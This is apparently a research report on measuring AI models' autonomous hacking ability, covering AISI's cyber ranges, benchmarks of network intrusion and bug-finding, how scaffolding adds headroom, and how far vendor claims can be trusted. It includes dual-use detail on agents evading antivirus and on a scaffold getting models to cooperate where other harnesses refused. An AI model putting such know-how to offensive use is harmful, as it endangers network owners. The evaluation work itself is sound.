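Small changes in reliability have a large effect on long attacks. If each of the 32 steps had the same chance of success and one failure ended the attack, raising the reliability of each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%. In AISI's range, however, the model can retry a failed step and isn't penalized for setting off alerts, so its real reliability per attempt could be much lower than these figures. It might therefore do far worse on a network where failures get it thrown out.

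Models with downloadable weights are some way behind on this range. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out less than seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of the long task. The gap has probably narrowed since. *Sovereign by necessity?* (August 2026) concludes that autonomous attacks on weakly defended company networks are no longer confined to a few closed models.

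### The Zero Energy result

Zero Energy is a much better defended network. AISI built it over five months with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its main features. Three separate systems handle accounts and permissions, one each for corporate, management and research computers. Administrators have a dedicated workstation for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and automatic endpoint protection looks for malicious activity on individual computers.

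The models started on their own machine, with a connection to the network but no passwords. They had to obtain the stored, scrambled form of the research administrator's password. AISI gave them this goal and no further guidance.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, not counting one that an unrelated fault cut short. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 78%, at the 95% confidence level. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The widely reported time of 5 hours 18 minutes came from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50.

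Both models did original security research during the attack. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges, where a model could succeed by finding the planted weaknesses. This is evidence that skill in vulnerability research helps inside a network when the model can experiment freely.

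The endpoint protection was automatic, and the models could experiment freely because no security team or AI system was there to investigate alerts and respond. AISI had also switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network had no cloud services or real users. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that these omissions both help and hinder an attacker, since a smaller network is easier to search but has fewer ways in.

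AISI also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing computers. The models therefore started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower give models a foothold by design, so none of the three ranges measures how well a model breaks in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of Zero Energy.

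| Range | Planted route | Defences | Best published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes | Weak; no defensive tools, active defenders or penalties for alerts | 6 of 10, later Mythos Preview |
| Cooling Tower | Yes | No defensive tools, active defenders or penalties for alerts | 3 of 10, later Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | No | Separated account systems, protected administration, signed or encrypted traffic and automatic endpoint protection; no active defenders | 12 of 12, GPT-6.2 Astra |

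### Getting in from outside

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a test by researchers at Fudan University, covers initial access. The researchers gave six agents the addresses of 15 real web applications with 110 vulnerabilities in total. Each agent had up to 150 steps and two hours. The best, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5, found and exploited an average of 16% of the vulnerabilities per run, and 28% across three runs.

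These rates are low compared with GPT-5.5's 90% on XBOW's benchmark, but they count every vulnerability in an application, and an attacker needs only one. In three runs, GPT-5.5 exploited 31 vulnerabilities across 12 of the 15 applications. Not all of them would let an attacker into the network behind the website, but the agent came much closer to being useful to an attacker than to finding every vulnerability.

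Most failures came from agents not exploring enough. GPT-5.5 found 35% of the vulnerabilities two interactions away from the starting page, but only 11% of those six away. Telling an agent which pages were vulnerable raised its success rate by as much as 22 percentage points. Products like XBOW's have mapping components designed to solve this problem, so using such a platform might improve the result considerably.

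### Networks with defenders

Liu and colleagues also built eight company-like networks with 156 internal computers. Only 43 of these were part of a possible attack route, and the rest were decoys. Some networks had antivirus software or honeypots, which are fake services set up to catch intruders. In a few, an AI agent defended the network, reacting to suspicious activity such as repeated failed logins.

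Starting from one entry point, GPT-5.5 completed 32% of the tasks on average and 44% across three runs. The other five agents averaged 15% or less. Results varied a lot between runs. On one vulnerable service, for example, GPT-5.5 used a standard attack tool and failed in one attempt, but wrote its own exploit and took over the computer in another.

The agents were better at getting past simple defences than at avoiding detection. When antivirus software deleted a malicious file, some agents changed the file and quickly regained access. But they also repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. This had little effect on their scores, which were based on the number of computers they took over, but a real security team could have used those warnings to stop the attack.

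*Sovereign by necessity?* notes that the NCSC had similarly observed in March 2026 that attacks by the models of the time tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. Staying unnoticed is the stage with no automatic check, no way to retry without consequences and no code to read, so by the transfer argument, gains should be smallest here. Training a model specifically to avoid detection might change that, though.

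There is little good evidence on how much an active defender would reduce a strong model's success. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attacking agents succeeded between 0% and 55% of the time once an automated defender started closing ports and changing rules. Alias Robotics is promoting its own defence technology, and the range is too wide to support a general estimate. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra has not yet faced one, so its perfect score on Zero Energy does not show how well it would do against a defended network.

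### What an engineered system could add

AISI normally runs a simple agent, and it accepts that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the agent could improve results on Zero Energy. The two Astra models' success rate can't rise any further, so an engineered system could only make their attacks faster, cheaper or quieter. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so its results could improve substantially. AISI notes that more time, more tokens or different prompts might have been enough for it to succeed.

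The failures Liu and colleagues describe suggest where engineering would help a weaker model. Agents wasted many steps on decoys. In one network, the agent broke into the company's internal wiki but didn't search it systematically, so it missed the passwords that led to the next computer. A coordinator with a list of computers, a record of every password found and a fixed routine for searching each new machine would address both problems. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes a similar weakness, in which models do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to sequence them or recover from their own errors.

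Giving GPT-5.5 more concrete hints raised its score on the internal networks from 32% to 46%. This gain roughly indicates how much the agent could improve with better reconnaissance, but it is probably an overestimate because some hints named the exact weaknesses. Some of the remaining failures may be due to the two-hour limit, which is far shorter than the median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy.

AISI also used models to look for misconfigurations in its own cloud infrastructure. The methods that took more human effort, such as building an automated test or having a person work alongside the model, gave more conclusive results. This was a defensive exercise on one organisation's systems. The comparison of AI agents with professional testers on a live network is stronger evidence that engineering matters for this kind of work, because it attributed differences among GPT-5 agents to their scaffolds.

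Not all of the engineering that helps find bugs would help break into networks. DARPA's finalists and the 2026 pipelines got much of their strength from running many workers in parallel. A hundred agents testing logins on one company's network would be easy to notice. An attacker would do better to use the extra workers on a private copy of the target's software and send only the finished exploit to the real network. The part of the system that acts on the live network would have to be slow and selective, and there has been little reason to build that ability into published hacking systems.

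### Attacks on real organisations

Attackers have also started to use engineered systems. In November 2026, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent frameworks. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Google's group has seen both criminals and advanced hacking groups, many of which work for states, adopt these frameworks. According to the article's headline, one framework turned flaws into working attacks without human help.

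Google observed attackers using the frameworks, but its statement that this activity "crosses a significant threshold" is a judgement about the trend, as is the explanation that attackers want to speed up intrusions with several stages. It is also hard to tell from outside how autonomous the attacks were. Google can see how people use its own Gemini models, but for other companies' models it presumably has to rely on traces such as tools and logs. Google can learn from a log which commands an attacker ran and how quickly, but not always whether a person chose the target or helped the agent when it got stuck.

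*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers are using frameworks that security professionals built for authorised tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The most prominent framework is Artex. The NCSC says the attacks exploit no new weaknesses and the tools give a typical attacker "no new capability". The tools' advantages are speed, scale, persistence and low cost.

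So far, real attacks don't look like a direct result of better bug-finding. In early November, the NCSC pointed out that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, yet experts had not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The increase the agency described three weeks later involved familiar weaknesses. This may be partly because developers restrict their strongest models and partly because attackers rarely need a zero-day. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, most of them by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*).

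These reports cover only the attacks that somebody noticed. If agents are noisy, defenders will mostly catch the careless ones, so the recorded incidents will make AI attackers look clumsier than they are. An attack that used a new vulnerability well might not show up in the statistics for months. The familiar weaknesses in the NCSC's account are therefore good evidence of what cheap frameworks do at scale, but much weaker evidence that nobody is using the strongest models to break in through bugs that only those models have found.

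## Measuring headroom directly

Most of the comparisons so far can't show how much an engineered system adds to a model. XBOW, for example, ran different models on one platform, which measures the difference between the models. To measure headroom, an evaluator has to run each model in a simple harness and in an engineered system, with the same tasks and budget. The evaluator then has to run the engineered system without a model.

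### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator does this with 100 tasks, an old model and a new one. These results are invented:

| Tasks solved | No model | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple harness | 0 | 20 | 45 |
| Engineered system | 25 | 40 | 80 |

The old model's headroom is at least 40 − 20 = 20 tasks, and the new model's is at least 80 − 45 = 35. (A better system might exist, so both are lower bounds.) The floor is 25. The interaction is the difference between the two headrooms:

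$$(80 - 45) - (40 - 20) = 15$$

A positive interaction means that the simple harness understates progress as well as ability. The new model solves 25 more tasks than the old one in the simple harness, but 40 more in the engineered system. The evaluator also can't measure headroom once and add the same number to every later score.

Whether headroom is growing depends partly on how it is measured. The engineered system doubles the old model's score and multiplies the new model's by 1.8, so headroom shrinks when measured as a ratio of scores. It grows when measured as the share of failures the system removes, which rises from a quarter for the old model to nearly two thirds for the new one.

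The floor matters most for the old model. If the engineered system solves every task that the simple harness or the fuzzers can solve alone, the fuzzers could account for anywhere from 5 to all 20 of the old model's extra tasks. They could account for at most 25 of the new model's 35, so at least 10 need the model. To narrow these ranges, the evaluator has to record which tasks each set-up solved, not just how many.

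One run on 100 tasks is also too little data. If the four results vary independently, the 95% confidence interval for the interaction runs from about −3 to 33, so the true interaction could be zero. Using the same tasks for all four results usually narrows the interval, as does repeating the runs.

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a similar experiment with medical tasks, is a useful guide to what else an evaluator should hold fixed. It uses the same model version, maximum input length, deadline and set of random seeds in every harness. It also counts extra model calls, such as those that summarise the history, towards the budget. A hacking experiment would also have to count the coordinator's calls and the fuzzers' processor time.

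Even a careful swap can undervalue a system that the model isn't used to. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, trained a model on simple web tasks. When they reversed the order in which the harness presented the same information, the model's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Some harnesses that looked worse at first gave better results once the model was trained further in them. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) cites another experiment in which training one model through different harnesses raised its score by 0.6 points in its own developer's harness and by 22.6 points in Codex. An attacker who can train an open-weight model in an engineered system may therefore get more out of that system than a test without such training would suggest.

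### GPT-5 in three systems on a live network

Among studies of network attacks, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* comes closest to this design. Researchers from Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the security company Gray Swan AI had several agents and ten paid professionals attack a university's computer science network of about 8,000 computers. The researchers built one of the agents, ARTEMIS, which has a supervisor that can start any number of sub-agents, writes a specific prompt for each, and passes their findings to a validator.

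Participants scored points for each finding according to its severity and technical difficulty. Three of the systems ran GPT-5 and found something:

| System | Valid findings | Score | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 6 of 11 | 53.2 | 10 hours counted |
| Codex | 4 of 7 | 38.6 | Under 20 minutes |
| CyAgent, a simple agent from the Cybench benchmark | 4 of 5 | 19.4 | Just under 2 hours |

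ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as much as CyAgent with the same model. Their numbers of valid findings differed much less, so the gap comes mainly from how severe and difficult the findings were. ARTEMIS also worked far longer. It splits long jobs into sessions, summarises its progress and resumes with a cleared history, while the two simpler agents declared themselves finished early. Telling them to keep going might therefore close some of the gap.

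The researchers also ran ARTEMIS with GPT-5 on Cybench's hacking puzzles, where it solved 48.6%, compared with 45.9% for CyAgent, a difference they attribute to chance. An evaluator who tried both systems only on puzzles would conclude that a simple agent like CyAgent is good enough, and would underestimate what GPT-5 can do on a real network.

A second version of ARTEMIS, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the sub-agents and a mixture of models as supervisor, scored 95.2 and beat nine of the ten professionals. It was 42 points ahead of the GPT-5 version, whereas in CyAgent, Sonnet 4 scored 23.6, about 4 points more than GPT-5. This looks like a large interaction between model and scaffold, but the two ARTEMIS versions also had different supervisors, so it isn't clear how much of the 42-point gap is due to Sonnet 4.

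Claude Code and MAPTA refused the task and found nothing, although ARTEMIS used the same models without refusals. A system can therefore raise a score just by getting the model to cooperate. This helps an attacker, but an evaluator who tests a model without safeguards has already removed the refusals and shouldn't expect the same gain.

The researchers then chose four vulnerabilities that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed, and gave it hints. With some level of hint, ARTEMIS found each one at least once. The researchers conclude that its main difficulty was recognising where a weakness might be, not carrying out the attack. If so, even ARTEMIS left some of GPT-5's ability unused.

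The evidence comes from one network and one run of each system. The university's staff also knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked, so the scores don't measure how well the systems would do against active defenders.

### Bug-finding with the model held fixed

CyberGym is a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities. In its main setting, an agent gets the source code and a description of a bug and has to produce an input that triggers it. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) introduces a framework called NOOA and compares it with other systems that run GPT-5.5:

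| System | Solved | Internet access |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 64.9% | Blocked |
| Codex with instructions for the submission format | 83.5% | Open |
| OpenAI Daybreak | 85.6% | Unknown |
| NOOA | 86.8% | Blocked |

The 22-point gap between plain Codex and NOOA may overstate the headroom, because Codex closes most of it once it has instructions for submitting its answers. Codex also had internet access in that test, so it may have looked some answers up. If the instructions explain most of the gain, plain Codex could already trigger many of these bugs but lost credit because of problems submitting its answers.

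Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from the same benchmark. It describes MDASH, a system of more than 100 specialised agents built by a team that includes several former Team Atlanta members. MDASH scored 88.45% with generally available models, and Microsoft argues from this that the system around the models contributes substantially. Showing this would require a score for the same models in a simple harness, which XBOW's comparison also lacked. Codex with submission instructions was only 5 points behind MDASH. Some of MDASH's failures also had little to do with finding bugs, such as inputs formatted for the wrong fuzzer.

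Differences of a few points on CyberGym are hard to interpret. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that different bugs can crash in the same functions, so a crash doesn't prove that the agent triggered the bug in the description.

*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task. The agent gets no description and has to find a bug, trigger it and write a patch that passes the project's tests. With limits of $10 and 90 minutes per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 10.6% of 615 tasks in Claude Code and on 5.4% in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands often read whole files where Claude Code searched for the relevant lines, so it used up its budget faster.

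Removing the $10 limit added more percentage points than changing the harness did. It raised Opus 4.6 from 37.9% to 62.6% on an expanded set of 920 tasks, with Claude Code as the harness both times. The harness change produced the larger proportional gain, since it nearly doubled a low score. When Opus 4.5 failed, a fresh attempt with a summary of the first and an explanation of what had gone wrong raised its overall success rate from 34.1% to 41.2%. Shi and colleagues write that retries without this guidance mostly failed again.

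*Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone et al., 2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. The worst scaffold solved 7 and the best two solved 15 each. Four scaffolds running in parallel solved 17 between them, and 19 when they could share their findings. A difference of two challenges could easily be chance. The scaffolds had the same time limits, but their total costs ranged from $727 to $5,122, so the comparison isn't at a fixed budget. The team, most of whom work for Alias Robotics, chose a mid-strength model because a stronger one would solve the easier challenges in any scaffold, so the differences may be smaller for the best models.

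Another way to measure a system's contribution is to remove one part at a time. Sheng and colleagues did this with the rebuilt FuzzingBrain, which found 36 of the 40 planted C bugs from DARPA's final. It found 30 without the component that verifies suspected bugs, and 35 without the background fuzzer, though it took longer. The background fuzzer therefore explains little of the 10-bug gap between FuzzingBrain and Claude Code, although a second fuzzer, which targets suspicious code, was still running in that test.

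This result also shows how much a component's apparent value depends on the order in which components are added. Plain fuzzing can find 30 of these 40 bugs without a model, yet removing the main fuzzer from the complete system loses only one bug, because the other components can find nearly all the same ones. The fuzzer would therefore get most of the credit if an evaluator started with it and then added the model, but very little if the evaluator started with the model.

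### Whether stronger models gain more

The invented example has a positive interaction, but real results vary. The best test in hacking is Lee and Brumley's *ExploitBench* (2026), the exploit-writing benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. It uses 41 known bugs in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Lee and Brumley gave each of nine models three attempts per bug, with up to 300 turns per attempt.

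Each model ran in the same plain loop, then again with automatic coaching. The coaching told a model to test its work if it had gone 50 turns without doing so, to concentrate on its best lead when three quarters of the turns had gone, and to continue if it stopped early. The table gives the number of bugs on which at least one attempt reached each stage, for five of the models:

| Model | Controls some memory inside V8: plain | Coached | Runs its own code: plain | Coached |
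|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 35 | 37 | 18 | 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

At the memory stage, GPT-5.5's score rose by nine bugs with coaching and Gemini's fell by eight, so the effect of coaching differed by 17 bugs out of 41. Gemini's drop was partly technical, because calls to the model failed about three times as often with coaching, which ended attempts early. Still, Gemini scored higher than GPT-5.5 in the plain loop and lower with coaching. Lee and Brumley warn that developers can't replace one model with another and leave the coaching unchanged.

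They also ran GPT-5.5 in Codex, where it reached the memory stage on 20 bugs and ran its own code on one. Codex cut the cost per attempt from $51 to about $10 but added little at the final stage. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs in the plain loop, so neither Codex nor coaching came close to making up for the weaker model.

Evidence from outside security is mixed too. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* tested the prediction that weaker models would gain more from scaffolds. It found the opposite on the harder questions, where Opus, the strongest Anthropic model in the experiment, had the largest gap between scaffolds, at 28 points. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of published results, found that on coding tasks the gap is narrower for later models. Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for the later Opus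 4 and 4.5 range only from 73.2% to 77.6%.

These findings are compatible because a stronger model may make better use of a complicated system but can't gain much on tasks it nearly always solves. NOOA's results on software bugs fit this explanation. Its lead over another open agent, OpenCode, shrank from 8.0 points when GPT-5.5 ran without extended reasoning to 3.6 points at the highest reasoning setting.

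Researchers also disagree about whether the model or the harness matters more. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites an experiment in which twelve models in one harness differed by up to 16.8 points, while one model's score varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the opposite example from a software benchmark. Six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other in a standard harness, but moving one of them to Claude Code changed its score by 9.5 points. The answer depends on which models and harnesses the researchers include, since six leading models are likely to score closer together than twelve models of varying strength.

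### Patching with ten combinations

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) varies both the model and the framework on DARPA's 63 planted bugs. The team tested ten combinations of five models and four general coding agents, because only GitHub's Copilot could run all five models. Each agent got the source code, the crashing input and the crash report, and had three attempts to write a patch. If a patch failed the automatic checks, the agent saw the error message. The team then reviewed the patches by hand.

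The best combinations of model and agent correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs, and the weakest fixed about 36. In 2025, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed 33 in the same setting. The choice of model made more difference than the choice of agent, which usually changed the result by only a few patches. For example, Opus 4.6 was clearly better than Opus 4.5, while the model developer's own agent often did no better than Copilot with the same model.

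Each combination ran only once, and with scores around 45 out of 63, chance alone could move a result by several patches. The comparison also covers only general coding agents, so it doesn't measure what a specialised patching system might add. Adding an agent to choose between patches did help. When several agents had each produced a patch that passed the checks, another agent picked the best one, and the combination matched or beat the best single agent. Choosing among three patches worked about as well as choosing among ten.

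*Prism* (2026) reports much larger gains from specialised engineering. Its system, which uses several teams of agents, fixed 77 of 92 vulnerabilities from the competition, a success rate 27 to 70 percentage points higher than those of the alternatives tested. This would be strong evidence of headroom in patching if the alternatives used the same model and a similar budget.

Neither result is much evidence about attacks, because an agent that starts with a crashing input doesn't have to find the bug, which is usually the harder part. In tests by Shi and colleagues, Opus 4.5 patched 82.3% of the bugs when it was given a crashing input, but succeeded on only 19.2% when it had to find a bug itself.

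### Running the competition systems elsewhere

DARPA's finalists published their systems' code, so an evaluator could in principle put a new model into Atlantis and measure the result, but this was difficult in practice. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, examined all seven systems and found that the teams had built them for the competition's cloud, which no longer exists. Atlantis alone needed more than 20 cloud machines and 42 terabytes of storage. Three teams later released versions that run on one computer, and a fourth published instructions for running its system on one. But in every system, the parts depended on each other so heavily that a researcher couldn't combine the fuzzer from one with the patcher from another.

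OSS-CRS is a framework that provides the services each team had built for itself. Suppose an evaluator wants to run Atlantis on the photo program. The work has three phases:

1. In the prepare phase, OSS-CRS builds Atlantis's own tools. They don't depend on the target, so the evaluator can reuse them on the next project.
2. In the build phase, it compiles the photo program with the sanitizers and other instrumentation that Atlantis needs.
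3. In the run phase, it starts Atlantis's components and collects the crashing inputs they find.

A common interface replaces the competition's services. A system can use it to submit a crashing input, fetch files, or have OSS-CRS rebuild the program with a patch and run the tests. The evaluator sets limits on processor cores, memory and model spending in one file. All model calls go through a single program that tracks their cost and rejects calls once spending reaches the limit.

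Several systems can also run at once. Each writes its findings to a folder, and OSS-CRS removes identical files and copies the rest to the other systems. One system's patcher can then start from a crashing input that another system found, without either being built around how the other works.

This is close to what the invented experiment needs. Systems refer to models by general names, and the evaluator assigns a model to each name, so changing the model doesn't require changing the code. OSS-CRS also includes a plain libFuzzer system that uses no model, which could serve as a rough floor. Atlantis's own fuzzers with the models switched off would be a better floor, since Atlantis has more than one kind of fuzzer.

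Chin and colleagues moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding modules to OSS-CRS, spending between one and just over four days of work on each. They then ran Atlantis on eight open-source projects, with 24 hours, 16 processor cores and up to $50 of model use per project. That is about 2% of the computing that Team Atlanta had planned for each challenge in the final. Atlantis found 10 previously unknown bugs, including three of high severity. Maintainers had fixed or confirmed only four of the ten when Chin and colleagues wrote their paper. Model use cost at most $40 per bug found.

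Sheng and colleagues also ran the rebuilt FuzzingBrain outside the competition, on projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz service and on software from their laboratory's partners. It found previously unknown vulnerabilities, including at least one that traditional fuzzing had missed.

These results show that the systems can find real bugs on modest budgets, but they don't measure headroom. To measure it, someone would have to run the same models in a simple harness on the same projects, and run the fuzzers without a model. Chin and colleagues also leave to future work whether several systems together find more bugs than one system alone.

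### What an evaluator could and couldn't learn from them

OSS-CRS works only with projects set up for OSS-Fuzz, so each project needs at least one fuzz target. For other software, the evaluator has to write one first. A fuzz target also gives the system information. If it leads straight to the faulty code in the photo program, the system doesn't have to search the rest. The plain agent in the simple harness should therefore get the same fuzz targets. Otherwise, the engineered system's measured advantage will include the benefit of information the evaluator supplied.

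The bug-finding systems in OSS-CRS cover only C, C++ and Java, so they can't measure headroom on websites written in other languages or on the settings and passwords that matter inside a company network. Only Atlantis has been fully adapted, and other finalists' systems may be harder to adapt.

A more serious problem is that the teams' prompts and restrictions suit the models of mid-2025 and could hold back newer ones. An evaluator would have to update them for each model, but that extra effort would add another difference between the two sides of the comparison.

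The planted bugs are a ready-made test set with known answers, but they are becoming public and may end up in training data, and it isn't clear how much this matters. Shi and colleagues found almost no difference in success rates between older bugs and those disclosed after a model's training data ended. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 34.2% of the older bugs and 34.8% of the newer ones. *PatchBench* (2026), on a benchmark by Shen, Li, Mahajan and colleagues, reports that about one in four of the agents' fixes was a memorised patch. Models may remember patches more readily than how to trigger a bug. Memorisation would probably make measured headroom too small, because a model that remembers a bug can find it without help from the engineered system.

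Finally, the competition systems stop once they have found a crashing input and written a patch. To measure headroom for attacks, an evaluator would have to add a stage that turns each crashing input into an exploit, as OpenAI did in its kernel pipeline, and give the simple harness the same goal.

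## How far the claims can be trusted

Controlled comparisons are still rare. Most claims about AI hacking systems come from the people who built them, many of whom sell the system or the model inside it. Some critics sell a rival product. This is a reason to ask the same questions of every claim, though it doesn't make any of them false.

### Six tests

1. Does anyone know the right answer? If testers planted the bugs, they can count the ones a system missed. In ordinary software, they can count only the ones it found.
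2. What is the denominator? Fifty bugs from 60 attempts and fifty bugs from 60,000 attempts are very different results.
3. How much did people do? Staff may choose the targets, give hints or throw out bad reports before anyone else sees them.
4. Did someone select the results? An article about three impressive bugs doesn't reveal how typical they are.
5. Has an outsider confirmed them? The most useful outsider is the maintainer who has to write the fix, because a false report wastes that person's time.
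6. Can others inspect the system? With the code and access to the model, a sceptic can repeat the work.

| Test | DARPA's competition | XBOW's HackerOne reports | Anthropic's findings | OpenAI's kernel findings | AISI's evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer known | Yes, for 63 planted bugs | No | No, but sanitizers confirm memory errors | No, but working exploits confirm flaws | Yes, each task has a fixed goal |
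| Denominator | Planted bugs | Reports sent, but not sites tried | Reports sent; number of runs for a few projects | 2,308 suspected flaws | All completed runs |
| Human role | None during the round | Staff helped choose targets and reviewed every report | Contractors checked reports | People checked exploits and patches | Set-up only |
| Selection | Little | Staff could hold reports back | Strong for showcased bugs, weaker for the totals | Totals for a whole run | Little |
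| Outside confirmation | Organisers and a later academic study | Website owners, for some reports | Maintainers, for a minority so far | Maintainers, for a minority so far | AISI is itself independent of the developers |
| Open to inspection | Yes, all seven systems | No | Simple method, restricted model | No | Method described, tasks mostly private |

The competition's results are the most trustworthy, though they are weaker for bugs that nobody planted. CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* reports that the systems patched 11 of the 12 real Java bugs that DARPA first announced, and none of the six in C. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits, so they had an interest in a good result, but the planted bugs and published code gave them little opportunity to influence it.

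### XBOW's first place on HackerOne

In June 2025 XBOW announced that its product had reached the top of HackerOne's US ranking, ahead of thousands of human researchers. HackerOne awards points based on the number and complexity of the bugs a participant gets resolved, so a system that can scan thousands of websites at once can collect a lot of points from modest bugs. HackerOne also scores each bug's impact from 1 to 50. XBOW scored around 17, according to CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins compared it to people who make a living from many small bugs rather than a few critical ones.

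XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the outcome of nearly 1,060 reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Triaged (acknowledged, but mostly not taken further) | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

Of the 886 reports with a verdict, website owners had accepted 433, or 49%. Duplicates usually describe real bugs that somebody else reported first, and counting them raises the share to 72%. "Informative" reports are harder to judge. XBOW says many came from companies whose rules exclude certain classes of bug or flaws in other firms' software, so some were probably real too. If all of them were real, the share would be 96%.

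XBOW's article also states that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners", which its own figures contradict. Its founder, Oege de Moor, was more careful, telling CyberScoop that XBOW itself had validated every bug it reported and that its false-positive rate ranged from 0 to 10% depending on the type of bug. NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne* credits XBOW's success to validators that don't rely on a language model, but XBOW says a model sometimes helps with validation.

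The severity figures also don't establish how serious the accepted bugs were. XBOW reports that over 90 days owners rated 54 of its submissions critical, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, which makes a third of them critical or high. But those ratings cover 885 submissions, and owners had accepted only 433 in total. At least half of the rated submissions must have been duplicates, informative, not applicable or still undecided.

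XBOW describes the product as needing no human input, but its staff built the scoring system that picked promising targets and sorted out some of the companies' rules by hand. One company that didn't allow automatic scanners removed XBOW from its programme. Staff also reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. XBOW doesn't report how many findings they rejected, so readers can't tell from the acceptance rate how accurate the product is without human review.

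HackerOne later separated companies from individuals in its rankings. Prins explained that XBOW is a company with several people and venture funding behind it. According to HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI*, the new ranking still prioritizes quality through measures called Signal and Impact.

Other critics said the bugs were shallow. The security specialist Amélie Koran called them mostly "surface material", and Casey Ellis, who founded the rival bug-bounty platform Bugcrowd, noted that such tools do best on bugs a program can easily confirm. De Moor disagreed and promised harder examples. In March 2026 XBOW described a 48-step attack in which the agent started from a low-severity flaw and eventually reconstructed a file from the server, byte by byte, using the pixel values of an image. This is good evidence that the product can carry out long attacks, but it doesn't show how often they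 succeed.

The ranking also had commercial value. XBOW announced $75 million in new funding the same day, while De Moor told CyberScoop that the bounties brought in less than the product cost to run.

### What happened to the laboratories' reports

In its April article on Mythos Preview, Anthropic claimed thousands of serious vulnerabilities, but maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential ones. The figure of thousands was partly an extrapolation. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed with the model's severity rating to within one level in 98% of cases. Carlini and colleagues then estimated the number of serious bugs by assuming that the remaining reports were equally accurate. The team sent its highest-severity bugs for human review first, so those 198 reports may not have been typical.

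By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects, according to its public dashboard, as quoted by Openwall (2026), a security project with a widely read mailing list. Maintainers had patched 97 of them, or 6%, and 88 of those had a public advisory or catalogue number.

Anthropic's own update on Project Glasswing, the programme that gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, contains a much higher figure. According to the update, as quoted in a repost on longform.social, 1,587 reports (90.6% of those assessed) were valid, and 1,094 were of high or critical severity. These figures come from triage, the checking that Anthropic organises, so they don't measure what share of reports maintainers accepted.

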